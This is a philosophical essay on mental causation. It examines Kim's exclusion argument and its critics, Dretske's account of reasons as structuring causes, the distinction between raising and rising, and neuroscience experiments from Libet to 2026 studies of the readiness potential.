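Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, raises a different objection. If the woman's neural properties exclude her mental ones as causes, the same reasoning should apply at lower levels. Her neural properties depend on the biochemistry of her brain, the biochemistry depends on atoms, and the atoms depend on elementary particles. Each level should therefore lose its causal power to the one below, until only the particles cause anything.

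There may not be a lowest level. Block cites physicists who suspect that the particles we now call elementary have smaller parts, and he thinks it is an open question whether the division ever ends. If it doesn't, the exclusion principle implies that causal power drains away entirely and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physicists haven't found a lowest level, nobody knows whether cancer ever kills people. We should obviously reject this argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle along with it. He adds that educated people once believed matter was infinitely divisible and still found out what causes what.

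Kim had already replied that Block's picture confuses two kinds of hierarchy. One ranks things by size, so that a person is at a higher level than her cells, and her cells than their molecules. The other ranks the properties of a single thing. The woman's desire and the state of her brain are both properties of her, so they are on the same level in the first hierarchy. Exclusion applies to properties of the same thing, so it doesn't transfer power from people to their cells. Large things can also have powers their parts lack. For example, a ten-kilo sack of potatoes can break a shelf that would hold any one of the potatoes.

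Block accepts that this stops power from draining out of Socrates into his cells. But Socrates also has biochemical and atomic properties, and the reply doesn't stop power from draining into those from his neural properties. Kim conceded that exclusion within a level was still a problem, and proposed to solve it by identifying a thing's larger-scale physical properties with the arrangement of its parts. If being water just is being made of H₂O molecules, neither can exclude the other, because whatever one causes the other causes too. The draining therefore stops at the first property that is identical with an arrangement of smaller parts.

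This works only where such identities hold, and Block doubts that they often do. Diamond and glass are both rigid, and the same laws of motion apply to both while they stay rigid, but their molecules are arranged quite differently. So rigidity can't be identical with either arrangement. Kim could divide rigidity into several properties, as he divided pain into human pain and octopus pain, but then he would have to do the same with temperature, which takes different forms in solids and gases. Kim's main aim in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003) was to answer this objection. Still, if rigidity can be realized in several ways without losing its causal power, it is hard to see why a desire can't. Dependence theorists avoid the problem because they don't think that lower-level causes have to exclude higher-level ones.

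### Relevant properties that don't do the work

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise called program explanation. Suppose that water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass by hitting it hard enough. The temperature of the water did not itself break the glass, but it made it almost certain that some molecules or other would. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programmed for" the cracking. The analogy is with a computer program, which ensures that the machine will do something that gives the right answer, although the machine's electrical activity produces that answer.

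On this view, the woman's desire is causally relevant to her raising her arm but doesn't produce the movement. The desire ensures that her brain is in one of the states that will raise her arm, and whichever of those states it is in produces the movement. Thomasson, in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*, defends a similar division between explaining something by its causes and explaining it by what determines it, and argues that the two kinds of explanation don't compete.

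When people hear that she wanted a taxi, they learn that her arm would have gone up even if her neurons had fired slightly differently, and program explanation accounts well for this. But it leaves Kim's claims about production intact, so someone who worries that her desires don't do anything may not find much comfort in hearing that they are relevant. She may be asking for too much, though. The molecules that broke the flask are made of smaller things, so perhaps they too only programmed for the cracking. If there is no lowest level, flasks might crack even though things at every level are only relevant to the cracking and nothing produces it.

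### Powers that mental and physical states share

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson wanted mental states themselves to cause behaviour. They hold that a mental state's causal powers are a subset of the powers of the physical state that realizes it. Yablo's pigeon Sophie, trained to peck at red things, illustrates this. Being scarlet gives a target the power to make Sophie peck and the power to set off a device that detects only scarlet. Being red gives it only the first power. Similarly, the woman's brain state has the power to raise her arm and the power to produce a certain pattern on a scanner, and her desire has only the first.

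If so, her desire and her brain state don't compete, because they raise her arm by the same power. Karen Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this with two children who hold hands and throw one rock through a window. They don't break it twice over, as they might if each threw a rock. The view also improves on the comparison with a hammer, which dents clay only because its head does. For Shoemaker and Wilson, the desire is like the head, and the brain state is like the whole hammer.

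Bennett thinks this solution requires more assumptions than it appears to. The desire and the brain state must have the very same power, not just two powers that are exactly alike, since two exactly similar rocks can still overdetermine the breaking of a window. Powers must therefore be things we can count and tell apart. Wilson says that her talk of powers is only shorthand for what a property contributes to its effects, and that it doesn't commit her to any controversial theory. Bennett doesn't claim to have shown that Wilson is wrong, but she doubts that Wilson can take the sharing literally and also remain neutral about what powers are. She also points out that the view defines mental states of the relevant kind as having some powers, so anyone who doubts that desires have effects will deny that they fit the definition.

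Bennett's own solution doesn't mention powers. She holds that two causes overdetermine an effect only if it would still have occurred had either happened without the other. With M for the woman's desire and P for her brain state, both of these would have to be true:

- (M and not-P) □→ her arm rises
- (P and not-M) □→ her arm rises

They must also be non-trivially true. But if P guarantees M, the second describes an impossible situation, so it can be only trivially true and the case fails the test for overdetermination. Bennett admits that this assumes the desire is a cause and doesn't prove it. She thinks that is enough, because one can refute an argument against a claim without proving the claim. This is a fair reply to Kim, but it doesn't explain how a desire could help to produce a movement, and anyone who thinks that causes are producers will still want to know.

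### What would decide the question

Further work in physics and physiology could settle part of the dispute. If physicists found that their basic laws had to mention a one-way relation of bringing about, Loewer's main objection would fail. If they found a lowest level, Block could no longer object that nothing would cause anything, but he could still object that only particles would. The muscle evidence already counts against the claim that agency requires production at every step. People raise their arms by removing something that blocks muscle contraction, and nobody concludes that they don't really raise them.

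The rest depends on what we want a theory of mental causation for. If we want to know whether the woman would have kept her arm down had she not wanted a taxi, dependence is what matters. Dependence also seems to be enough for much moral responsibility. A man who lets a bath overflow because he can't be bothered to turn off the tap hasn't produced the flood, but it is still his fault. Production matters if we want to trace how the movement came about, or to find out whether the desire helped produce it. We can't learn that from dependence, since some dualists can accept dependence too, as Rellihan pointed out.

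Hall thinks that production and dependence are both legitimate concepts of causation, although Russo quotes him as saying that production seems in some sense more "central". If he is right, Kim and his opponents may each be right about one of the concepts. A sufficient physical producer might exclude any separate mental producer, even though a person's arm rising still depended on her desire. Kim would then also have to show that dependence isn't enough for agency, which is hard to do given how muscles work.

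## Whether reasons explain the bodily movement or the behaviour

Kim and most of his critics assume that if a woman's desire for a taxi and the state of her brain compete as causes, they compete to cause the same thing, the rising of her arm. Some philosophers reject this assumption and think that neural causes explain why her arm rose, while her reasons explain why she raised it. *The Dual Explanandum Strategy* (Vicente 2002) discusses a dualist version of this approach, which is named after the explanandum, the thing an explanation explains. Dualists who accept causal completeness have to say that mental events cause only things that completeness doesn't cover, and Vicente argues that these effects must also meet further conditions that are hard to satisfy. Fred Dretske, a materialist, developed the best-known version of the approach in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*.

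### Dretske's account of behaviour

In Dretske's account, behaviour is the process of an inner state, C, causing a bodily movement, M. When a woman raises her arm, C is a state of her brain, M is the rising of her arm, and her raising it is the process of C causing M. Blinking and snoring are also behaviour, but they aren't actions, because their inner causes aren't reasons.

A process of this kind can have both a triggering cause, which sets it off, and a structuring cause, which explains why C leads to M rather than to something else. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause is what someone did when installing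 it, perhaps years ago. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske compared the thermostat with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. Her entrance makes him believe she is there, and the belief makes him stand up. We can also ask why this belief makes him stand up rather than whistle. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske as saying that when we explain behaviour by an agent's reasons, we are "always looking for a structuring cause".

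An electrician connects a thermostat's sensor to the heating because the sensor responds to temperature. If it responded to humidity, she would have connected it to something else. So the information that the sensor carries helps to explain why it controls the heating. Dretske thought that learning can do for an animal what the electrician does for the thermostat. Suppose a young bird learns to avoid a poisonous caterpillar:

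1. Striped caterpillars put the bird's brain into state C. All the striped caterpillars nearby are poisonous, so C carries the information that a poisonous caterpillar is present.
2. The bird eats one and is sick.
3. The sickness changes its brain, so that C now makes it turn away.
4. The next day the bird sees another striped caterpillar, goes into state C and turns away.

The sight of the stripes triggers the bird's turning away. But C used to let the bird peck, and it now makes the bird turn away because C indicated something poisonous. If C had indicated only that the sun was out, turning away whenever C occurred wouldn't have kept the bird from getting sick, and the connection would probably not have lasted.

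By "indicated" Dretske meant something strict. C indicates a poisonous caterpillar only if

P(poisonous caterpillar | C and the background conditions) = 1

Indicating something isn't enough for believing it, because a belief can be wrong and an indicator can't. If harmless striped caterpillars move in, C stops indicating poisonous ones. Dretske proposed that C acquires the function of indicating poisonous caterpillars when learning connects it to a movement because of what it indicated. If the bird then turns away from a harmless caterpillar, C is failing in its function, like a stuck fuel gauge, and the bird has something like a false belief. Dretske also gave desires a role, since a rat that has learned to press a bar for food won't press it unless it is hungry. He identified a basic desire for food with the rat's tendency to form connections between what it perceives and whatever movements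 bring it food.

### Content that depends on surroundings

Dretske's theory was meant to solve a problem about content, which Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth illustrates. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, which he called XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Suppose a woman on Earth has a twin there who is the same inside, ignoring the water in their bodies, and neither knows any chemistry. When the woman on Earth says "water", she means H₂O, and when her twin says it, she means XYZ. Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, but other philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, extended it to thoughts. If they are right, the two women have beliefs with different contents, although nothing in their heads is different.

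Now suppose that both women are thirsty and reach for a glass. Their brains send the same signals to their muscles, and their arms move in the same way. So the content of a belief seems to make no difference to how anyone's arm moves. According to Delić's *Burge on Mental Causation*, neuroscience sorts states by the intrinsic properties of the body, while psychology sorts them by their content. Since content depends on what is in the rivers, it would be surprising if it moved muscles.

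One response appeals to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker's head. Both women might be thinking of the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the rivers around them, which could explain why they both reach for the glass. But words such as "river" and "liquid" may also depend on surroundings for their meaning, so it is hard to say what the shared content is. Jerry Fodor once proposed that narrow content is a rule that gives an ordinary content once we specify where the thinker lives. Such a rule isn't true or false by itself, so it isn't what we usually mean when we say what someone believes.

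Dretske could keep ordinary content, because his structuring causes can lie outside the head and in the past. The woman on Earth reaches for the glass because she learned to do so by drinking H₂O, while her twin learned by drinking XYZ. These liquids don't have to act on the twins' muscles today, because they have already affected how their brains developed. The twins' arms move in the same way, but identical movements can have different causes, so this doesn't show that what they learned from was irrelevant.

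Dretske's theory answers the problem about content better than it answers Kim's problem about exclusion. Ludwig reports that Dretske later admitted he hadn't clearly separated the two problems in his book, and agreed that his theory should mainly address the first. Ludwig also complains that the book's only reason for thinking content depends on history is that it must if content is to explain behaviour. That may be true of the book, but the Twin Earth thought experiment gives at least some independent reason to think that content depends on more than the brain.

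### Whether learning explains what someone does now

Ludwig finds it implausible that we are asking about someone's learning history when we ask why she did something. A stranger who asks the woman at the kerb why she raised her arm doesn't want to know how she learned to hail taxis. Dretske could reply that an explanation can depend on history without mentioning it. If I say that a shop accepted a coin because it was genuine, I don't mention the mint, but the coin is genuine only because the mint made it.

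The reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The woman has known how to hail taxis for thirty years, and she raised her arm this evening because she wanted a taxi this evening. Her history may explain why wanting a taxi makes her raise her arm rather than whistle. The stranger probably knows that already, and wants to know what she was trying to get. In Dretske's account, biological events made her arm move at that moment, and content explains only why those events have the effects they do.

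*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to comparing the duke's standing up for the queen with the thermostat's turning on the heating. Dutch has several words for "because". Of these two cases, *doordat* fits only the thermostat, while *aangezien* fits only the duke, because it suggests that someone has considered what to do. The paper infers that English uses "cause" for two different things. But a third word, *omdat*, fits both cases, and a language can have a special word for one kind of cause. For example, English speakers don't call a deliberate collision an accident, though deliberate and accidental collisions both have causes.

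A different objection concerns someone with no history. Ludwig asks us to imagine we were convinced that someone, perhaps one of us, had existed for only five minutes. He thinks we would still explain what this person did by citing her reasons, but Dretske's theory rules this out because she hasn't learned anything. Suppose that an exact duplicate of the woman at the kerb came into existence by chance. It would raise its arm, get into the taxi and give the driver her address, but according to Dretske's theory it wouldn't have wanted to go anywhere.

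Some philosophers accept this result. Davidson thought that a duplicate of himself, created by lightning in a swamp, would have no thoughts, however well it imitated him. Ludwig anticipates this reply and changes the example to a person who has existed for thirty years but didn't get her dispositions from the kind of learning Dretske describes. Ruth Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, explores the idea that evolutionary history gives mental states their functions. That idea might help with a bird that avoids striped caterpillars from birth, but not with the duplicate, because it has no ancestors.

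I don't think the duplicate refutes Dretske, because our intuitions about such a strange case may be unreliable. But it shows how little history contributes to what happens next. A shopkeeper will accept a perfect forgery as readily as a genuine coin. The history of genuine coins explains why she accepts coins that look like that, but she responds to the look of the coin in front of her. The woman's muscles likewise respond to her brain as it is now, however it came to be that way.

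### Whether meaning is the structuring cause

Even if we are looking for structuring causes, content may not be one of them. Ludwig points out that in Dretske's theory C has no content until it has the function of indicating something, and it gets this function only when it already causes M. So its content comes too late to explain why it came to cause M. In the bird's case, C came to cause M because it indicated poisonous caterpillars, which it did before the bird had any belief about them.

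Ludwig shows the problem by putting Dretske's definition of content into the explanation. "C makes the bird turn away because C represents a poisonous caterpillar" becomes:

C makes the bird turn away because (C causes some movement because C indicated a poisonous caterpillar).

The bracketed words mean that a certain explanation is correct. But if Anna is late because her train broke down, the breakdown is why she is late, not the fact that her lateness has that explanation. Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that C represents whatever it used to indicate. But then almost everything would have content, since anything that lasts for a while indicates something. A tree's rings, for example, indicate its age, but nobody thinks the tree has beliefs about its age.

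At a conference in 1991, Dretske replied to Ludwig that content points to the real structuring cause. Ludwig asks why we don't just mention that cause. An easy answer is that we can often find out what someone believes without knowing how she learned it, and we could then infer something about the cause from what she believes. But Dretske had written that any theory on which meaning isn't causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset", and his own theory doesn't meet this standard if content only points to a cause.

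Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, take the objection further. They argue that Dretske has to distinguish meanings more finely than is plausible, and that facts about information would explain behaviour better than facts about meaning. They then argue that the real structuring causes are facts about things occurring together, not facts about information. In the bird example, C carries information because striped caterpillars nearby are always poisonous. But the bird's brain changed because it was in state C on one or two occasions when the bird ate something poisonous. It would have changed in the same way if most striped caterpillars had been harmless and the bird had happened to eat poisonous ones.

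This seems right about what changed the bird's brain. Dretske could still say that C's reliability explains why the bird was likely to have such an experience, much as the temperature of the water programmed for the cracking of the flask. Reliability also matters if the bird has to be sick many times before it learns. Either way, reliability would be at least one step further back in the explanation than Dretske thought, and content would be further back still.

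### New plans and actions done only once

Dretske's examples work best when an animal does the same thing repeatedly, but people's beliefs don't usually lead to one particular movement. In Ludwig's example, I believe that you have insulted me. If I'm timid, I may do nothing. If I'm easily angered, I may insult you back, hit you or start plotting against you, and next week I may respond to the same belief differently. Learning might explain why the belief makes me shout, if shouting has worked before, but not why it makes me write to your employer for the first time.

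*Content, intention, and explanation* makes a related distinction in discussing Dretske. Some behaviour is coherent because of how an animal's inner structure fits its environment, so that each step leads to the next. A bird that has placed one twig, for example, may see a gap that prompts it to place another. Other coherent behaviour can't be explained this way. Suppose the woman arrives in a city where taxis stop only for people who hold up a newspaper. Someone tells her this, and she buys a newspaper and hails a taxi with it once in her life, though nothing has ever rewarded her for holding one up.

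Dretske could say that learning gives a state a role, which is to produce different movements in combination with different states, rather than tying it to a particular movement. The woman learned long ago what taxis are and how to follow advice, and she can combine these in new ways, just as she can understand a sentence she has never heard before. Ludwig doubts that reward and punishment could give a state such a role. The role depends on what the state is about, but reward and punishment can work only through what reaches the animal's body. The bird's brain responds to light and sickness, and would respond the same way if something other than a caterpillar had caused them.

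People learn to hail taxis and can do it with newspapers, so learning can obviously produce flexible behaviour somehow. This objection therefore shows at most that Dretske's simple model of learning is inadequate. But even with a better model, the explanation of why she held up the newspaper would have to mention how her beliefs and desires combined that evening, not just their separate histories.

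### Alvarez and Hornsby on raising and rising

Alvarez separates actions from bodily movements without a theory of learning. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, criticizes a popular way of fitting explanations by reasons into natural science:

1. The mental states that go with a person's reasons are states of her brain.
2. These states of her brain cause bodily movements.
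3. These bodily movements are her actions.

Even causalists who agree with Alvarez that reasons are facts can use this argument. But she thinks "bodily movements" changes its meaning between the second step and the third. Brain states cause the woman's arm to rise. Her action is raising it, which Alvarez takes to be her causing it to rise. If her action were the same event as the rising, causing an event would be the same as the event caused, which Alvarez finds absurd. She concludes that neural states cause the results of actions, not the actions themselves, and that neuroscience explains only the results.

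Davidson held that a person's raising her arm is the same event as her arm's rising. He noticed a difficulty about where this event takes place, since the rising seems to be where the arm is and the raising seems to involve the whole person. But he could reply to Alvarez that "her raising her arm" describes the rising by its cause, just as "burn" describes an injury as one caused by heat. Nobody concludes from this that a burn is the heat's causing of the injury. Alvarez's argument works only if "raising" refers to a causing rather than to an event with a certain cause, and she and Davidson disagree about which it refers to.

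*Structural causation and psychological explanation* also objects to identifying actions with bodily movements, but proposes that the mental causes of actions are structural causes. Alvarez leaves open whether explanations by reasons are causal in some other way.

*Agency and Actions* (Hornsby, 2004) gives a different argument, using the example of a woman who spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She might do it by putting a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink, or by not turning up herself. If she doesn't turn up, there may be no bodily movement that is her spoiling the show, but her desire for revenge still explains what she did. Hornsby concludes that such explanations show why a person did something, not why an event occurred.

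The example counts against the claim that explaining an action always means finding the cause of a movement, but not against every kind of causalism. Hornsby herself thinks that explanations of actions are causal. If causation is dependence, the woman's desire for revenge can be a cause in both cases, because whether she spoils the show depends on it.

David Papineau suggested that "wanting to hail a taxi" can refer to the brain state that makes someone's arm move. Hornsby (2015), in *Causality and “the mental”*, asks why we should believe this, when all we know is that someone wanted a taxi and moved her arm in order to hail one. She thinks philosophers imagine people as boulders, which lie still until something pushes them. But a person is usually in the middle of doing several things. If Ann flattens dough while making bread, the flattening is part of making bread, and we needn't look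 for a separate belief and desire that set it off. In Hornsby's view, Ann is exercising a power to act, and causation isn't always a relation between one event or state and another.

This describes well how we understand what Ann is doing, and it recalls Anscombe's man at the pump. But it doesn't rule out that something in Ann's brain makes her hands move, and whatever powers she has, she couldn't flatten dough without nerve signals.

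### Whether explaining the rising helps to explain the raising

The woman can't raise her arm unless it rises, so it seems that anyone who explains why it rose has helped to explain why she raised it. Suppose an anaesthetist has blocked the nerves in her arm, and she tries to raise it to hail a taxi but can't. The blocked nerves explain both why her arm didn't rise and why she didn't raise it. When the block wears off and she succeeds, her working nerves must be part of the explanation. Alvarez could say that they explain only how she was able to raise her arm, not why she did. That distinction is useful, because the stranger at the kerb who asks why she raised her arm isn't asking about her nerves. But she had to be able to raise her arm in order to raise it, so neuroscience still helps to explain actions.

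Dretske's theory has more trouble with this objection. If behaviour is C's causing M, neuroscientists can explain C, M and the connection between them. Ludwig observes that structuring causes can be neural, just as triggering causes can. When the bird is sick, changes in its nerve cells connect C to turning away, and a neuroscientist could describe these changes without mentioning what C indicates. So reasons still compete with neural explanations, even if they explain the behaviour rather than the movement. Dretske can reply that the caterpillar is as physical as the neurons, and that a full physical history of the connection would mention it. That makes the caterpillar an earlier cause in the same chain, which is consistent with completeness but doesn't restore a role for the bird's belief.

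The objection also applies in the other direction. If someone asks why a woman's arm is up, "She's hailing a taxi" is a good answer. *Action and Agent* maintains, according to its abstract, that her purpose may be irrelevant to why her arm went up, although both the rising and the raising have causal explanations. That is true if a physiologist is asking. But her arm would have stayed down if she hadn't wanted a taxi, so her purpose seems to help explain where her arm is. Hornsby accepts something like this. She says that knowing why an agent brought something about makes it easier to understand why it came about, but only because we already understood that the agent had a part in it.

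If her reasons help to explain the rising even in this indirect way, the rising has both a neural explanation and an explanation by reasons, and Kim can ask how both can be right. He can ask a similar question about the agent, because Alvarez accepts that the woman and her neural states both cause her arm to rise. Alvarez could reply that the woman causes it partly by way of her nerves, but distinguishing raising from rising doesn't supply that account of how the two causes fit together.

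*Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation* (2005) argues that the success of our ordinary explanations can answer Kim only if mental and physical explanations explain different things. But this isn't enough if an explanation of one thing is also part of an explanation of the other. Ludwig suggests a more modest approach. The solidity of a desk explains why a computer doesn't sink through it, and so do electrostatic forces at the desk's surface. These explanations don't compete, because the forces make the desk solid. To say the same about the woman's desire for a taxi, we would need to know how facts about her brain make it true that she wants one.

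## Whether experiments show that intentions cause what people do

If a woman's intention starts the process that raises her arm, she must have the intention by the time that process begins. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested this in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* by comparing when people become aware of wanting to move with when their brains start preparing the movement. Many people have taken the results to show that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything.

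### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow build-up of negative voltage on the scalp comes before movements that people make at a time they choose. This readiness potential can begin more than a second before the movement. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them.

Libet and colleagues studied six students and got usable data from five. Each student watched a spot of light go round a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, she flicked her wrist or fingers whenever she felt like it, without planning when. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. In other series she reported when she became aware of actually moving. The averages, from series of 40 flicks each, were:

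| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student becomes aware of moving | 86 ms |

In most of the unplanned series, the readiness potential began about 350 ms before the student was aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

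The reports were not very accurate. On average, the students dated their awareness of moving to a time before their muscles became active, and when the researchers gave them faint pulses on the hand, they dated these about 50 ms too early. But correcting for that error would widen the gap. Treating the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision is harder to justify. Libet and colleagues averaged only recordings that ended in a movement, so they couldn't tell how often similar build-ups occurred without one.

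Libet himself didn't think conscious intentions were powerless. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he argued that people still have time to consciously veto a movement in the last 200 ms before it. For *There Is No Free Won’t* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard asked 13 people to choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly, and found that earlier brain activity predicted the choice. If earlier brain activity makes an intention to move powerless, it should make a veto powerless too, but it is hard to see why it would do either. Physicalists expect every intention to have causes in the brain, and an intention that has causes can still cause a movement, just as a domino that is knocked over can knock over the next.

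### Predicting which button someone will press

Libet's students chose only when to move. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues also let people choose between two buttons, one under each index finger. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they pressed either button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By their own reports, they made 88.6% of their decisions within the last second before the press.

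The researchers trained a computer program to predict which button a person would choose from patterns of brain activity. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried some information about the choice 7 seconds before the person reported making it. Scanners of this kind measure changes in the blood, which lag behind nerve cell activity, so the relevant activity may have occurred up to 10 seconds before the decision.

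However, predictions from these early patterns were right no more than about 60% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program used on Andersen's monkeys did much better. A scanner may miss most of the relevant activity, so the low accuracy doesn't rule out an early decision. But the patterns could just as well come from a slight leaning towards one button, which the person often didn't follow. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they didn't yet know where in the brain the final decision is made or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these areas have prepared.

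### Random fluctuations and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential isn't a sign of a decision at all. Their model works as follows:

1. The instruction to move at some point raises activity in the motor system, but not enough to start a movement.
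2. The activity then goes up and down at random. Its level at each moment depends partly on its level just before, so it drifts instead of jumping about.
3. Sooner or later it happens to cross a threshold, and the movement follows about 150 ms later.
4. Researchers take the stretch of recording before each movement, line the stretches up and average them.

Every stretch ends at a crossing, so the activity is high at the end of all of them. Because the activity drifts, it was probably fairly high just before that too. Several seconds earlier it could have been at almost any level below the threshold, and the ups and downs cancel out when the stretches are averaged. The average therefore rises smoothly towards the movement, even if nothing special happened when the rise began. Similarly, if a river's level drifted at random and we averaged the records leading up to many floods, the average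 would rise steadily, but we shouldn't conclude that each flood began when the average started to rise.

In mathematical form, the activity x changes over a short time Δt like this:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is the steady push from the instruction to move, and kx is a leak that grows as the activity rises. The last term is noise, where ξ is a random number that averages zero and c sets the size of the noise. Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, x would settle at 0.2, where the push and the leak balance, and the person would never move. Noise occasionally raises x to 0.3, and then she moves.

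Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people and could identify a readiness potential in 14 of them. They chose values for the model's push, leak and threshold that matched how long people waited before moving. The same values closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (r² = 0.96). This is better evidence for the model than a direct fit would be, because the researchers hadn't used the shape to choose the values.

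They also tested a new prediction in a second experiment, where a click sometimes interrupted people while they waited, and they had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity is always drifting, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. The fastest third of responses did follow a negative drift that began well before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because it came at random, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

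In this model, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. People in Schurger's experiment placed their urge to move an average of 152 ms before the movement, so Libet's gap largely disappears. The earlier fluctuation helps explain why someone moved just then, but it wasn't a decision, because a similar fluctuation at another time might have died away. In addition, *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the potential is positive in about a third of single trials, which is hard to explain if a negative build-up initiates every movement.

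Schurger and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect random activity, not that it does. Later evidence suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that recordings from different trials became more alike before people acted on their own initiative than before they acted on instruction. The model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that noise decreases before self-initiated actions. If the noise does decrease, some preparation probably occurs before activity crosses the threshold.

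### Choices that matter

Flicking a wrist for no reason is an odd example of an intentional action. The students in Libet's experiment had no reason to move at one moment rather than a second later, so it wouldn't be surprising if chance determined the timing. By contrast, a woman hailing a taxi raises her arm when she does because a taxi is coming.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared choices that mattered with choices that didn't. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, people pressed a key to choose which charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key people pressed. People took 2.33 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it didn't. When it mattered, 91% of their choices agreed with how they had rated the charities beforehand, compared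 with 52% when it didn't.

The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but couldn't reliably detect one before the consequential choices. The voltage sloped significantly downwards before arbitrary choices in 14 of the 18 people, and before consequential ones in only 5. Extra checks suggested that the difference in speed didn't explain this. The evidence that the potential was completely absent before consequential choices is weaker. The first analysis was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, gave a Bayes factor of 0.332, meaning the data were about three times as likely if the potential was absent as if it was present.

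Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with an extended version of Schurger's model, in which noise in motor areas settles arbitrary choices and a comparison of values elsewhere in the brain settles consequential ones. If they are right, we can learn little from Libet's result about why people give money to one charity and not another. Consequential choices may still begin unconsciously, with precursors other than the one Libet measured.

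### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) used a tone instead of a clock. People could press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but in some trials a tone sounded before they pressed. They then had to hold back and say whether they had already been preparing to press. Earlier studies had found that the readiness potential built up before the tone when people said yes but not when they said no, which suggested that it goes with a conscious intention.

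Gavenas and colleagues separated the trials in which the tone came too late for people to stop themselves. In the 20 people whose data they analysed, a build-up came before the tone in those trials. In the other trials, the build-up was no stronger when people said they had been preparing than when they said they hadn't. When the researchers put the late trials back among the "yes" trials, a pattern like the earlier result reappeared. So the early readiness potential probably doesn't mark the beginning of a conscious intention. Libet could have accepted that, because he thought the early activity was unconscious. Gavenas and colleagues found that Schurger's kind of model explained their results best, but they mention that the shape of the potential and the waiting times can also be explained by a model in which activity climbs steadily, at a different speed each time.

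Other recent results fit the older view that the potential reflects preparation. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, published in January 2026, describes an experiment in which 28 people bent their elbows against different loads. The potential was larger when the load was heavier. It isn't obvious why random fluctuations should be larger before a harder movement, though a harder movement may have a higher threshold.

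In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) asked 49 people either to choose between two colours of balloon or to accept the only colour on offer. A signal over the back of the head rose more steeply before faster decisions and reached the same level just before each response, as we would expect if it tracked a decision in progress. A form of the readiness potential also reached a fixed level, but its steepness depended less reliably on speed, so it looked more like a late stage in releasing the movement. Its size didn't differ reliably between free and forced choices. Fong and colleagues also cite studies in which the readiness potential was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones, the opposite of what Maoz and colleagues found. It is therefore still unsettled what the potential reflects.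 Even if it reflects preparation, people can prepare to do something without having decided to do it.

### Wegner on the feeling of willing

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that we infer that our intentions cause our actions, rather than experiencing this directly. In his view, we make this inference when a thought comes shortly before an action, fits the action and has no obvious rival as its cause.

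In an experiment Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, two people together moved a cursor over a picture full of small objects and stopped it from time to time. One of them was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other person was more inclined to say she had intended the stop if she had heard the object's name through headphones a few seconds before it than if she had heard the name half a minute before or just after.

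The experiment shows that people can feel they intended something that someone else did, but not that this feeling is usually mistaken, just as a conjuring trick doesn't show that we are usually wrong about what causes what. More importantly, the experimenters changed how strongly people felt they had intended a stop, not whether an intention produced one, so Wegner could be right about where the feeling comes from even if intentions regularly cause actions. Mistakes about which of our reasons we acted on are a separate problem.

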